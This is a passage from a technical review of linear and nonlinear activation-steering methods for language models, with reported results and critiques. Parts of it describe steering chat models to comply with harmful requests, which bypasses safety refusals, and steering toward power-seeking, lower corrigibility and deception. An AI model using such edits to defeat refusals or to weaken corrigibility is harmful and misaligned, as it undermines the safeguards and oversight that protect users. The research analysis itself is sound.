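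Other transport methods skip this step, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues criticise them for treating every input as if it came from the source. An average example that already has the concept would then go from 8 to 10 under the affine map, or to 12 under addition.

Covariances are also much harder to estimate than averages. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, an average has 4,096 entries, while a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Singh and colleagues compressed Llama 2 7B's activations to 768 dimensions before fitting the map, but the covariance matrix still had about 295,000 distinct entries.

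Matching averages and covariances matches the whole distribution only if each class forms a single, roughly Gaussian cloud. If the source has two separate clusters, an affine map produces two clusters, even if the target has only one.

### Gender and dialect

The gender experiment used the biography task described earlier. Singh and colleagues moved activations for men's biographies onto those for women's and then trained the profession classifier on the result. The table shows the gap between men and women in correct predictions, followed by overall accuracy:

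| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 / 79.9% | 0.168 / 67.6% | 0.143 / 78.6% |
| Translation | 0.141 / 79.7% | 0.094 / 67.0% | 0.139 / 79.7% |
| Affine map | 0.093 / 78.5% | 0.070 / 66.0% | 0.085 / 78.3% |

Translation did about as well as LEACE. Matching covariances reduced the gap further in all three models and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. It also broke up the clustering of biographies by gender. Afterwards, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, as expected by chance.

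The dialect experiment used a classifier to predict whether tweets in African-American English and Standard American English were positive or negative. Singh and colleagues raised the share of positive tweets in African-American English from 50% to 95% while lowering it in Standard American English. At 95%, the gap between dialects was 0.193 before editing, 0.069 after translation and 0.086 after the affine map, so covariance matching brought no benefit over translation here.

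Both edits also reduced accuracy at that setting from 90.7% to 64.7%, according to the paper's appendix, though the main text gives somewhat different accuracies. Part of the drop is harmless, because a classifier can score well on such lopsided data just by recognising the dialect. But accuracy was about 84% when the dialects were balanced, so sentiment should have been predictable without that shortcut. The edits probably removed information about sentiment too, because when nearly all the tweets in one dialect are positive and nearly all in the other are negative, the difference between the dialects' averages is largely a difference in sentiment.

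### Toxicity

In these experiments the edited activations only fed a classifier. The toxicity experiment tested generation, by editing GPT-2 Large's final-layer activations as it wrote each token. Besides editing only the activations closer to the toxic average, Singh and colleagues tried applying each map to every activation:

| Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity of replies | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
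| None | 25% | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Translation, toxic side only | 16% | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Affine map, toxic side only | 9% | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Translation, all activations | 11% | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Affine map, all activations | 3% | 36.4 | 54.0 |

WikiText is ordinary encyclopaedic text, so the last column measures the damage to text that needed no editing. Applying the affine map to everything more than doubled perplexity on WikiText, while translation barely raised it. Knowing the class matters much more for the affine map, presumably because it distorts unsuitable activations in every direction instead of shifting them.

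Singh and colleagues tested translation only with the unscaled difference of means. A longer vector would probably have reduced toxicity further, so the comparison doesn't show that the affine map beats translation at its best strength. Several older methods that require extra training or more computation did better than either. One of them, DExperts, reached 2% toxicity with a reply perplexity of 27.2.

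### Activation transport: one coordinate at a time

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, avoid the large covariance matrix by giving each coordinate a of the activation its own map:

a' = ωa + β.

In one dimension, optimal transport is simple. One sorts the source values and the target values, then matches smallest with smallest and so on up to the largest. The method fits the straight line that best predicts the matched target values from the source values. Its slope is

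ω = Σãb̃ / Σã²,

where ã and b̃ are the sorted source and target values minus their averages, and β makes the averages agree. (The paper prints b̃² in the denominator, which doesn't minimise the stated error and would stretch values that should shrink.)

With ω = 1 in every coordinate, the method adds the ordinary difference of means. The scaling is new, but it does not account for correlations between coordinates. It also depends on the choice of coordinates, which is arbitrary in the residual stream because the stream has no privileged axes.

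The team fits the maps from the first layer to the last, so that each accounts for the edits before it. A strength λ blends the original activation with the edited one,

h' = (1 − λ)h + λT(h),

where T is the full map, so λ = 1 means complete transport. When the aim is to remove a behaviour, the method leaves alone any value outside the range it saw in the source data, where the fitted line is least reliable.

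Rodríguez and colleagues compared the affine maps with translations fitted in the same way. The truthfulness rows give accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with one correct option:

| Test | No steering | Translation | Affine maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies, Gemma 2 2B | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Toxic replies, Llama 3 8B | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma 2 2B | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
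| Truthfulness, Llama 3 8B | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

Scaling made no clear difference to toxicity. It improved truthfulness slightly, by 0.9 points in Gemma and 0.3 in Llama. On Gemma's toxicity test, it raised perplexity on Wikipedia to 14.8, compared with 14.2 for translation.

The affine maps had a clearer advantage in that their best strength was easier to predict. In a test of seven everyday concepts, they worked best at λ ≈ 1, as the theory predicts, and a judge model found the concept in about 87% of the sentences. Translation worked best at about 2.5. Inference-time intervention gave similar results to the affine maps, but at a strength of about 5, and its best strength differed between tasks. The scaling in the affine maps may therefore remove the need to search for the right strength, even where it doesn't improve the best result.

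### Training the maps together

Fitting one layer at a time can't account for how an edit will affect later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, which keeps the coordinate-wise maps but trains them all together. It runs source sentences through the edited model and target sentences through the original one, then adjusts every ω and β to reduce the total mismatch between the two sets of activations across layers. An optional penalty leaves most coordinates unedited.

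LinEAS reduced toxicity in Gemma 2 2B by a factor of 5.5 using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. In the same comparison, contrastive activation addition damaged the models so much that its toxicity scores meant little. However, the team ran it at its default strength but searched for a good strength for inference-time intervention, so the result shows little about addition at a well-tuned strength.

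As *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes, both methods average the activations over each sample's tokens before fitting their maps. They then apply the maps to the activations of single tokens, which vary more than the averages do, so a token's activation can lie well outside the data used to fit the map.

LinEAS also treats every input as source text. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues extended it by training a gate for each layer together with the maps. When they trained with only the matching objective, the gates stayed almost fully open for every input. The gates became selective only after the team added a penalty for changing activations on neutral text.

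### Several clusters

Toxic comments include threats, insults and slurs, and their activations may lie in different regions. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, model each class as a mixture of Gaussian clusters instead of one cloud. Their method, CHaRS, has four steps:

1. Divide the source activations into K clusters, and do the same for the target.
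2. Use optimal transport to compute a *plan*, which says what share of each source cluster goes to each target cluster and favours nearby pairs.
3. For each source cluster i, compute a displacement Dᵢ from its centre to the average of the target centres it is paired with, weighted by the plan.
4. Move each activation by a mixture of these displacements, with more weight on nearby clusters.

The operator is

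h' = h + α(w₁D₁ + … + w_K D_K),

where α is the strength and the weights wᵢ depend on h and sum to 1. With one cluster, this is addition of the difference of means. Abdullaev and colleagues assume equal covariances within each pair of clusters, so each Dᵢ is a translation, but the mixture as a whole is not affine.

They tested CHaRS by steering seven chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests. It succeeded more often than addition in every model, by 1 to 7 percentage points. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, it succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 91% for addition. The two methods ran at almost the same speed, and the models' average scores on general benchmarks were within about a point of each other.

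With 104 test requests, a gain of 1 point is a single request. The number of clusters, K, had no consistent effect. The paper plots scores for K from 1 to 15 on two models, and the best scores match those in the main results, so some of the gain may come from choosing the best K on the test requests.

More tests in Qwen 2.5 7B show which parts of the method helped:

| Version | Success with 1 cluster | Success with 5 clusters |
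|---|---|---|
| Equal covariances, optimal transport | 91% | 95% |
| Equal covariances, nearest-cluster pairing | 91% | 77% |
| Equal covariances, uniform pairing | 91% | 42% |
| Separate variance for each coordinate, optimal transport | 86% | 87% |

Optimal transport was clearly the best way to pair five clusters. But when each method used its best number of clusters, nearest-cluster pairing reached 94%, one request behind optimal transport. Adjusting the variances made steering less effective than translation. Abdullaev and colleagues suggest that they had too little data to estimate the variances, a problem that would be even worse for full covariance matrices.

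Replacing the affine maps of activation transport with CHaRS reduced toxic replies from 0.67% to 0.53% in Gemma 2 2B, from 1.93% to 1.23% in Llama 3 8B and from 1.80% to 1.03% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose slightly in all three models. The comparison did not include plain translation, which had matched the affine maps at reducing toxicity.

### When clustered steering is just addition

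Makarov (2026) made that comparison in *One Vector or Many?* and proved that the average of the displacements Dᵢ, weighted by the sizes of the source clusters, always equals the difference of means, whichever plan is used.

In an invented case with the usual averages of 4 and 8, the source has 75% of its activations around 2 and 25% around 10, and the target has 75% around 7 and 25% around 11. A sharp plan pairs each source cluster with one target cluster. A blurred plan spreads each source cluster over both target clusters, which moves the source cluster towards the overall target average of 8.

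| Source cluster | Sharp plan | Blurred plan |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2 (75%) | +5 | +6 |
| Around 10 (25%) | +1 | −2 |
| Weighted average | +4 | +4 |

If an activation's weights are 75% and 25%, it moves by 4 under either plan, as it would with addition. Clustering changes the result only when the weights differ from the cluster sizes.

With the default settings of the CHaRS toxicity code, the edit hardly varies from token to token. The code clusters averages of whole texts, and the cluster centres lie so close together and so far from any single token that every token is almost equally far from all of them. Makarov found that the average edit differed from the difference of means by less than 3% of its length. At a strength of 2, CHaRS and difference-of-means steering produced identical text for about half the prompts.

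Makarov also ran the original CHaRS code at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and IBM's Granite 3.1 2B. In all eight tests, CHaRS was statistically equivalent to adding the difference of means, within 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. This doesn't contradict the results on harmful requests, which used activations from the last token of each prompt. Makarov didn't test harmful requests, but in Granite, CHaRS did outperform addition when its clusters were built from last-token activations.

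A more selective version, with 32 clusters of single tokens, a sharp plan and weights that strongly favoured the nearest clusters, also beat addition. At a strength of 3, it left 39% less toxicity than addition in Gemma and 61% less in Granite. Its perplexity was also 7% and 13% lower, respectively, than that of addition at a strength that gave equal toxicity. The reduction in toxicity also appeared with two other classifiers in Granite, but with only one of them in Gemma. At a strength of 1, the two methods did not differ significantly.

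The selective version needed the sharp plan; with a blurred plan, it produced repetitive fragments at a strength of 3. The invented case may explain why. Tripling the blurred displacements moves the cluster at 2 to 20 and the cluster at 10 to 4, which reverses the gap between them and doubles its size. The sharp plan moves them to 17 and 13. If a model used the gap to distinguish two kinds of text, the blurred plan would badly distort that signal.

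Even the selective version's success may not come from treating tokens differently from one another. Makarov built another map from the same clusters that gave every token nearly the same push, and it left about 30% less toxicity than addition in both models. Nearly the same vector for every token, but a better one than the difference of means, was therefore enough to get most of the improvement in Gemma and about half of it in Granite. Adding the selective map's average push as a fixed vector would test this more directly, but Makarov has not done so.

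Other transport methods do not assume flat space. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) moves activations over the surface of a sphere, along a route that depends on the prompt.

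## Moving along curves and learning nonlinear edits

A method that moves activations over a sphere fixes the path's shape in advance. Other methods estimate the path from the model's own activations or train extra weights to produce the edit.

### Where a straight line leaves the curve

Suppose a concept's values lie on a circle of radius 10, and we want to move an activation from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (5, 5), which is only 7.07 from the centre, while the midpoint of the arc is (7.07, 7.07), which is still 10 from the centre. A straight line between opposite points passes through the centre, which is equally far from every value on the circle.

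In general, if the two points are an angle φ apart, the midpoint of the line is 10 cos(φ/2) from the centre. Here are the distances for seven evenly spaced weekdays:

| Move | Angle | Distance from centre at the line's midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Tuesday | 51° | 9.0 |
| Monday to Wednesday | 103° | 6.2 |
| Monday to Thursday | 154° | 2.2 |

The line also covers the days unevenly. Suppose later layers ignore the distance from the centre and use only the angle. On the straight path from Monday to Thursday, 36% of the length is nearest to Monday, 14% each to Tuesday and Wednesday, and 36% to Thursday. On the arc, the shares are 17%, 33%, 33% and 17%. Raising the strength steadily along the line would therefore produce a long stretch of Monday, then a quick change to Thursday.

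The effect of adding a fixed vector also depends on the starting point. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday gives a point 17.6 from the centre that is still closer in angle to Thursday than to Friday. Rotating by 51° in the plane of the circle moves each day to the next, so a rotation is enough for an exact circle, but a less regular curve needs a method that fits its shape.

A straight edit can still reach a known target, since the line from Monday's average to Thursday's ends exactly at Thursday's average. Problems arise at the values in between, and when one vector is used from many starting points.

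### Which concepts lie on curves

The best evidence for editing along a curve comes from cyclic quantities. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B did about as well on weekdays and better on months. They then trained a probe that maps the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle, moved that point to a different day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

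The researchers also moved the point to positions where no real day lies, at distances from the circle's centre ranging from zero to twice the normal radius. The pattern of Mistral's answers suggested that the angle encodes the day. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" lay partway between Monday and Tuesday, so the circle seems to represent continuous time as well as seven separate days.

A visible circle doesn't prove that a model uses it, though. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. The team also found few clear cases among 1,000 clusters of SAE features from GPT-2, and they don't know whether few such features exist or their method missed them.

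Activations for ordered quantities can lie on open curves. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues found open curves for letters of the alphabet and people's ages, and loops for weekdays and months (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026).

For personality and safety-related behaviour, the evidence is less direct. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, averaged activations for about 2,000 personas and tested which measure of distance best predicted which personas behaved more alike. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time. Rescaling the directions raised this to 64.3%, measuring along a chain of neighbouring personas gave 65.8%, and doing both gave 68.2%. Rescaling does not require curved space, so about a third of the improvement is compatible with flat space.

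Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, report distortion in activations for four behaviours, including power-seeking and corrigibility. They trained neural networks to compress the activations, used a learned measure of length to find the shortest route between pairs of points, and divided that route's length by the straight-line distance in the compressed space. They take ratios well above 1 as evidence against a linear geometry. But the compressed space has an arbitrary scale, so a flat set of activations could also give a ratio other than 1. The learned measure also lengthens routes through regions where the networks disagree. The differences between behaviours are more informative than the ratios, though they too could result from the arbitrary scale or disagreement between the networks.

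### Manifold steering

Wurgaft and colleagues call their method *manifold steering*, a manifold being a curve or curved surface. It needs prompts with known answers, and the answers must have a known order. For weekdays, the steps are:

1. Record activations at layer 28 and reduce them to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation.
2. Average the activations for all prompts with the same answer, which gives one point per day.
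3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, through the seven points in order.
4. While the model runs, choose a position on the curve and replace the activation with the point at that position.

If γ(u) is the activation at position u on the curve, and u₀ and u₁ are the start and end positions, the edit is

h' = γ((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁),

where t runs from 0 to 1. The original activation does not appear in the formula, so every prompt gets the same replacement, as in a clamp on the whole activation. Fitting the curve is cheap and so is looking up a point on it. The main requirement is the labelled, ordered examples.

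The baseline replaced the activation with a point on the straight line between the same two averages. To measure how natural the results were, the team fitted another curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and added up how far the steered outputs strayed from it, so lower is better. They also checked whether distances between activations matched distances between outputs:

| Task | Correlation of distances: curve / line | Straying from ordinary outputs: curve / line |
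|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 |

Probability shifted smoothly from one day to the next along the curve, but it jumped along the line between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of the line, some unrelated tokens became more likely than any day.

The team also ran the test in reverse, which gives stronger evidence. They chose a smooth path through the model's ordinary outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to lie on the fitted curve. The resulting paths resembled the curve more than they resembled a straight line. For weekdays, the paths scored 0.77 and straight lines 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match to the curve. For ages, the scores were only 0.47 and 0.24, so the curve describes ages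 less accurately.

A similar method worked on surfaces. A model read a long random walk over a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words. Moving its activations along a fitted surface then changed either the predicted row or the predicted column, with little effect on the other.

These results are good evidence that steering to the middle of the straight line works poorly. They are weaker evidence against linear steering in general, because the spline passes through the averages for the days in between, while the line uses only the averages at its two ends. A linear edit can also target Wednesday directly if Wednesday's average is known.

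### Curveball steering

Manifold steering needs ordered values, which behaviours such as power-seeking don't obviously have. Raval and colleagues' method needs only examples with and without the behaviour. It takes a straight step in a different space and maps the result back, so the path in the original space is curved.

The new space comes from *kernel PCA* with the polynomial kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)^p,

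where γ is now a constant and p is 2 or 3. With p = 2, this works as if each activation had extra coordinates for the products of pairs of its original coordinates. Kernel PCA finds the main directions of variation in that larger space without computing all the extra coordinates. Call the map into the reduced space φ. To fit the edit, one maps the training activations through φ, averages each class, and takes the direction ẑ from one average to the other, scaled to length 1.

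At every generated token, the method then does the following:

1. Map the current activation h to φ(h).
2. Map φ(h) straight back and subtract the result from h. The difference is the part of h that the reduced space misses.
3. Move to φ(h) + αẑ, where α is the strength.
4. Map that point back and add the missing part.

In one formula,

h' = h + φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αẑ) − φ⁻¹(φ(h)).

The inverse φ⁻¹ is only approximate, because a point in the new space may not correspond exactly to any activation. Setting α to 0 leaves h unchanged, and p = 1 gives a straight edit. For higher p, the size and direction of the edit depend on h. The method has to map every token's activation into the new space and back. It also needs a large training set, in this case 8,000 to 10,000 generated conversations.

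They compared their method with addition along the difference of means on Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini. The first four rows below show the increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer, in percentage points. The other rows show the increase in a judge model's score out of 100.

| Behaviour | Llama: addition | Llama: Curveball | Phi: addition | Phi: Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
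| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |

Curveball did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, addition in five, and one was a tie. That falls short of the consistent advantage the abstract describes. In Llama's free text, addition did far better on humour and rudeness. Curveball's largest gain, on corrigibility in Phi, is hard to interpret. Addition barely changed any of Phi's multiple-choice answers but raised its trait scores by 61 to 90 points, so it evidently works in Phi. The range of strengths or the answer format may have limited its effect in the multiple-choice tests.

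The team also built artificial data on spheres whose curvature they could set. Addition and Curveball performed about equally at low curvature, but at high curvature addition pushed points far off the surface while Curveball kept them near it. This confirms that Curveball works as intended when the data are curved.

In real activations, they found that different clusters of examples needed different steering vectors, and that Curveball adjusted to them. But clusters don't have to lie on a curve, so a separate straight edit for each cluster, as in transport between clusters, could have the same benefit.

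### Learning an edit that depends on context

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, make no assumption about the shape of a concept. They don't edit activations directly. They train small additions to the weights that produce the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention, in every layer:

W' = W + ABᵀ,

where W is an original weight matrix, which stays frozen, and A and B are narrow matrices of rank 16. Queries and keys determine how much one token draws on another, and values determine what it takes from it. Changing these weights alters the attention between each pair of tokens by an amount that depends on both tokens, so the same trained weights push activations differently in different contexts.

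Each training example contains an instruction, a description of a concept, a preferred reply that expresses the concept and a rejected reply that doesn't. The team used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the weights to make preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. They trained once per model, on about 165,000 examples for the Llama and Qwen models and 62,000 for the Gemma models. Applying the method to a new concept requires no new vector or further training. The user describes the concept in the prompt under the heading "Steering Direction".

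They compared the method with the best-performing reference method for each of three benchmarks. AxBench covers thousands of concepts, CLaS-Bench tests whether a model replies in a requested language, and PersonalityBench tests personality traits. Higher is better, and the reference score comes first:

| Model | AxBench (out of 2) | CLaS-Bench (out of 100) | PersonalityBench (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
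| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.32 → 1.55 | 84.5 → 87.2 | 4.95 → 4.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.24 → 1.52 | 94.0 → 94.7 | 4.93 → 4.98 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.53 → 1.59 | 80.4 → 81.6 | 4.94 → 4.95 |

MetaSteer improved the overall AxBench score in all six models tested, though most of them followed the instruction itself slightly less well. The prompt already names the concept, so at least part of the effect comes from the prompt. The training may mainly teach the model to follow that part of the prompt. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training, one could test the untrained model with exactly the same prompt, either alone or with an ordinary steering vector added.

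Jafari and colleagues also checked how close to linear the effect was. For 150 concepts, they compared the average shift in the last layer with a difference-of-means vector for the same concept. The two agreed best for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and less well for concepts such as how a reply frames an argument. They acknowledge that a poor match doesn't show that a concept is nonlinear, since a different fixed vector might fit better. Their measure of the shift also includes the effect of adding the concept to the prompt.

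### Intermediate stages in text-to-image models

Intermediate values are easy to see in images. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) steered FLUX.1, a transformer that turns random noise into a picture matching a text prompt. For each concept, they wrote prompts for five ordered stages, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They started all five pictures from the same noise so that the pictures would differ mainly in stage.

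The three middle stages did not lie on the line between the ends. On a scale where 0 means exactly on the line and 1 means at right angles to it, most of them scored above 0.7. As the team strengthened a linear edit, the picture kept its original attribute for most of the range and then jumped to the target, with straight hair suddenly becoming curly or a young face becoming old.

Their alternative, KANSteer, uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a type of network built from adjustable one-variable curves. An encoder e turns an activation x into a single number, its position along the concept. A decoder γ turns a position into a point in activation space. Training asks the decoder to reproduce the differences between all pairs of stages and penalises positions that come out in the wrong order. The edit is

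x' = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

If γ is a straight line, the starting position cancels out, so the edit is ordinary addition. Each concept needs separate training on images from 800 random starts, and the encoder and decoder must run on every image patch at each edited block.

The team measured how closely the change in the picture matched the direction the text described (higher is better) and how far the pictures as a group differed from ones made by prompting (lower is better). In the fastest version of FLUX.1, KANSteer raised the first measure from 0.108 to 0.170 and lowered the second from 47.9 to 28.6. The same fitted curves also helped in two other configurations. When the team fitted the curves on only the first three stages and steered towards all five, KANSteer again beat the linear edit, so the curves carried some information about stages not used to fit them.

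The gains were largest for concepts with strongly curved paths. The best straight line missed 25% of the variation in the fitted curve for hair and 14% for facial expression. The path for human age was nearly straight, so the linear edit reached the target, though it moved through the ages less smoothly than the curved edit.

This comparison is fairer than most because both methods used the same training data and, for each stage, the strength that matched it best. Poor spacing of the strengths therefore can't explain the whole gap. But the linear method used one fixed direction for all five stages. Butt and colleagues did not test a separate vector for each stage, such as the average for wavy hair minus the average for straight hair. Each edit would still follow a straight line, but those for the middle stages would point directly at them. Even the curve left 47% of the variation between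 stages unexplained, compared with 62% for the line.

### What a better result from a nonlinear edit shows

A nonlinear edit can work better than a straight one even when the model encodes the concept along a line, because the nonlinear edit may have more trainable parameters or use more data. In Llama 3.1 8B, MetaSteer trains about 14 million parameters, while a steering vector for one layer has 4,096. Manifold steering uses more data when it also fits its curve to the days between the starting day and the target day.

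Strength also matters, and PersonaManifold is one of the few papers to measure how much. Xu and colleagues steered between pairs of personas through a chain of neighbouring personas, which they smoothed into a curve. The table shows the results in Llama for the pairs with the most curved paths. Consistency is the average similarity between replies at the same point on the path, and smoothness is the share of steps on which personality scores moved in the right direction.

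| Path | Consistency | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Rotation at fixed length | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Chain of neighbours, not smoothed | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Smoothed curve, fixed strength | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Smoothed curve, adjusted strength | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Adjusting the strength accounts for 0.03 of the 0.14 gain in consistency and 0.04 of the 0.17 gain in smoothness. Most of the advantage remains without it. (Repetitive replies would also score well on consistency, but human raters found the curved version more natural as well, at 3.82 out of 5 compared with 3.41.)

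Many nonlinear methods also vary the strength of the edit for each input. Dalili and colleagues, who move activations over a sphere, weaken the edit when an activation already matches the desired behaviour. They weaken it further, or switch it off, when the prompt looks unlike their training examples. Ordinary addition with the same two adjustments might produce some of the same gain, since gates helped addition in earlier tests.

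Steering vectors have uneven effects across prompts, which Raval and colleagues cite as a reason to doubt linear encoding. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains the same unevenness while keeping concepts linear, dropping only the assumption that their directions are at right angles. When directions overlap, the effect of steering along one can depend on how much of the other concepts the prompt already contained. Saturation in later layers can also cause unevenness.

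A convincing test would therefore change only the shape of the path. Curveball steering with p = 1 and KANSteer with a straight decoder would both do this while keeping the rest of each method the same. One could also match the size of the edits, as *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* does by giving its rotation methods the same range of angles. The gain should then grow with separately measured curvature. Xu and colleagues come close to testing this, since their advantage almost disappeared for pairs of personas joined by nearly straight paths. The reverse search of Wurgaft and colleagues is even stronger, because it recovered much of the curve from the model's outputs.

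### The case for straight edits

In many applications, only two states matter, such as refusing or answering, or calling a tool or not. A straight line can always connect the average activations for the two states, and if nobody needs the states in between, it may not matter that the line passes through unusual activations. The edit still has to produce a reasonable activation, which depends on the edit's strength and on where each activation started.

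At the very end of the network, a straight edit is exactly right for choosing between two tokens. Each token has an output vector, and the model scores a token by taking the dot product of that vector with the final activation h. As Jafari and colleagues show, following earlier work, the terms that turn scores into probabilities cancel when one compares two tokens:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = h·(e_yes − e_no),

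where e_yes and e_no are the output vectors. Adding s times the unit vector along e_yes − e_no raises this gap by s times the length of e_yes − e_no, whatever the prompt. The result covers one token at the final step, so it doesn't guarantee that a straight edit in a middle layer will control a whole reply. But it does show that a curved encoding earlier on is no obstacle to a linear choice at the end.

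Experiments on refusal support the same conclusion. In the tests of conditional steering, a fixed vector had more than enough effect, and a gate prevented most of the needless refusals without moving activations along a curve. Refusals that come from safety training also needed little more than one direction.

Straight edits also take less compute and are easier to check. One can compute a difference of means from a few hundred examples, inspect it and store it as a single vector. Even the circle of weekdays lies in a plane, and rotation within a fixed plane is a linear map.

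A fitted curve makes most sense when someone wants to set an ordered quantity to a particular value, or change it gradually, and has examples across the range. Wurgaft and colleagues have not yet tried manifold steering on refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, and they leave open whether such behaviours have a shape to fit.

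## How reliably edits control behaviour

Anyone who relies on an edit needs to know how often it works, whether it follows a line or a curve. An edit has a good *average effect* if behaviour, averaged over a test set, shifts the right way. Some inputs may still move the wrong way, so the *share of inputs moved as intended* must be measured separately. *Transfer to new prompts* means that an edit fitted on one kind of prompt keeps working when the system prompt or the user's wording changes. *Transfer across concepts and models* means that a method that controls one behaviour in one model, such as refusal, also controls other behaviours and works in other models.

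### How an average hides failures

Many papers measure steering on two-option questions. They take the score the model gives to the answer that shows the behaviour, subtract the score it gives to the other answer, and record how much steering changes this gap. Here are two invented vectors, tested on the same ten questions:

| | Vector X | Vector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the gap | +1.2 on all ten | +3 on six, −1.5 on four |
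| Average change | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Questions moved the wrong way | 0% | 40% |

X and Y would look equally good in a paper that reported only averages. Increasing Y's strength wouldn't fix its four bad cases. If the effects grow in proportion to strength, doubling it raises the average to 2.4 but moves those four cases to −3.

Addition with a positive s always raises the projection at the edited layer. If the model's behaviour on an input still shifts the wrong way, either the vector represents something other than the concept or later layers process the change in an unexpected way. Other operators can move the projection the wrong way at the edited layer. In the worked example, removal raised A's projection and a clamp lowered C's.

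### Early evidence on contrastive activation addition

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input separately. They tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about personas and attitudes. They added each vector at multiples from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the resulting gaps. The slope, which they call *steerability*, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

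Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets the edit shifted behaviour in the wrong direction for almost half of the inputs. The slopes formed a single cluster for corrigibility, one of the easier behaviours to steer, but two clusters for myopia, whose vector also did badly in the likelihood test of Pres and colleagues.

The answer labels explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets and very little in others. The corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and a vector for self-awareness worked better when the matching answer was A. This bias remained even though Tan and colleagues had shuffled the labels when they built the vectors. Correcting for the model's general preference for A or B wouldn't help either, because the bias affects how far steering moves the gap, not where the gap starts.

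Some behaviours hardly responded to the edits. The paper suggests that the datasets may have been too small or of too low quality, that the model may not encode these behaviours linearly, or that what people regard as one behaviour may be several in the model. It does not test these explanations.

### Transfer to new prompts, concepts and models

To test transfer, Tan and colleagues inserted instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's question. They then steered with vectors built under different instructions or no instructions. Datasets that were easy to steer in the original setting were usually easy to steer in the new one. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the datasets kept the same order, was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Steering was weaker on average in the new settings, especially in Qwen.

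Vectors also transferred somewhat better between settings where the unsteered model already behaved similarly. The correlations were weak, but the pattern is inconvenient for users, who often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

The rank correlation between the two models' steerability across datasets was 0.77, so the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both. This doesn't show that a vector from Llama would work in Qwen. The paper concludes that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Since both models answered the same questions, the cause could be the concepts or the quality of the questions.

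The kind of concept matters too. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also known as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), compared addition with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored how strongly the replies showed each behaviour, out of 100:

| Type of behaviour | Addition | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
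| Persona types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

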